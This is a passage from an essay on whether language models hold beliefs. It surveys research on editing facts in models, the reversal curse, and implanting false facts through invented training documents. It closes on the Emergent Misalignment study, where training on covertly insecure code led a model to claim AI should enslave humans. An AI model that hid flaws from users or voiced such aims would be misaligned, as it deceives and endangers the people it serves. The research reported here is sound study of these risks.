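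Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may be right that the sentences in Isabella's file are beliefs and desires, but the file would still not be a complete set of her premises. She invites people and not furniture, although her file does not say that furniture can't come to parties. By the standard that makes the sentence about five o'clock a belief, she also believes that furniture can't come, and only the model's weights can account for that belief.

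### Changing one fact

Researchers can also alter the information stored in a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau, Andonian and colleagues changed a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a model's beliefs depend on one another as a person's do, an edit like this should change its answers to related questions.

Early tests found that editing one fact in a language model often failed to change the facts that follow from it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran, Yoran and colleagues (2023) assembled 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in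 the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

Ordinary training has similar gaps. A person who knows who Tom Cruise's mother is can usually name her son. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 often could not do the same. It named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

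It is not always clear which related answers should change after an edit. If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, should it also say that somebody moved it there, or that Paris never had it? As with Mara's late train, there are several ways to restore consistency, and logic alone does not determine which is right. Hase, Hofweber, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list this among twelve open problems in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. To get a definite standard, they trained a small model on artificial data in which some facts made others more or less likely, and calculated how an ideal Bayesian would respond to each edit. The edited model usually gave the new answer, but its probabilities for related facts did not change as the ideal Bayesian's would have.

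Later tests suggest that even the edited answers are less reliable than they first appeared. Yang, Sun, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, noticed that earlier researchers had often fed the model the correct answer piece by piece while testing it. When Yang's team let models answer as they would in normal use, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the methods failed almost completely.

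Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving a model a new fact: small edits to its weights, instructions in the prompt, and training on many invented documents that took the fact for granted. They tested whether the model used the fact in estimates several steps removed from it and kept to it when challenged, and whether the fact looked like genuine knowledge inside the network. Small edits and prompts did not implant facts deeply. Training on documents often did, but not when the new fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, such as a law of physics.

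This is roughly what Quine's picture of belief would lead one to expect. A claim that conflicts with a great deal else is hard to maintain, and a set of documents helps because it changes many of the surrounding beliefs as well. The poor result for prompts also matters to anyone relying on a starting text. A model may draw the right consequences from a sentence in front of it, as Cohen and colleagues found, and still abandon the sentence when a user questions it. (If the sentence is false, that may be the sensible response.)

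These experiments are about facts, but in an experiment on behaviour, a narrow change spread much further than anybody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

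The code was equally insecure in both versions, so its effect on the model depended on the reason for writing it. The model may not have acquired new desires, and a sceptic could say that it learned to imitate a villain. Either way, its trainers had changed far more than the code it wrote. Experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025).
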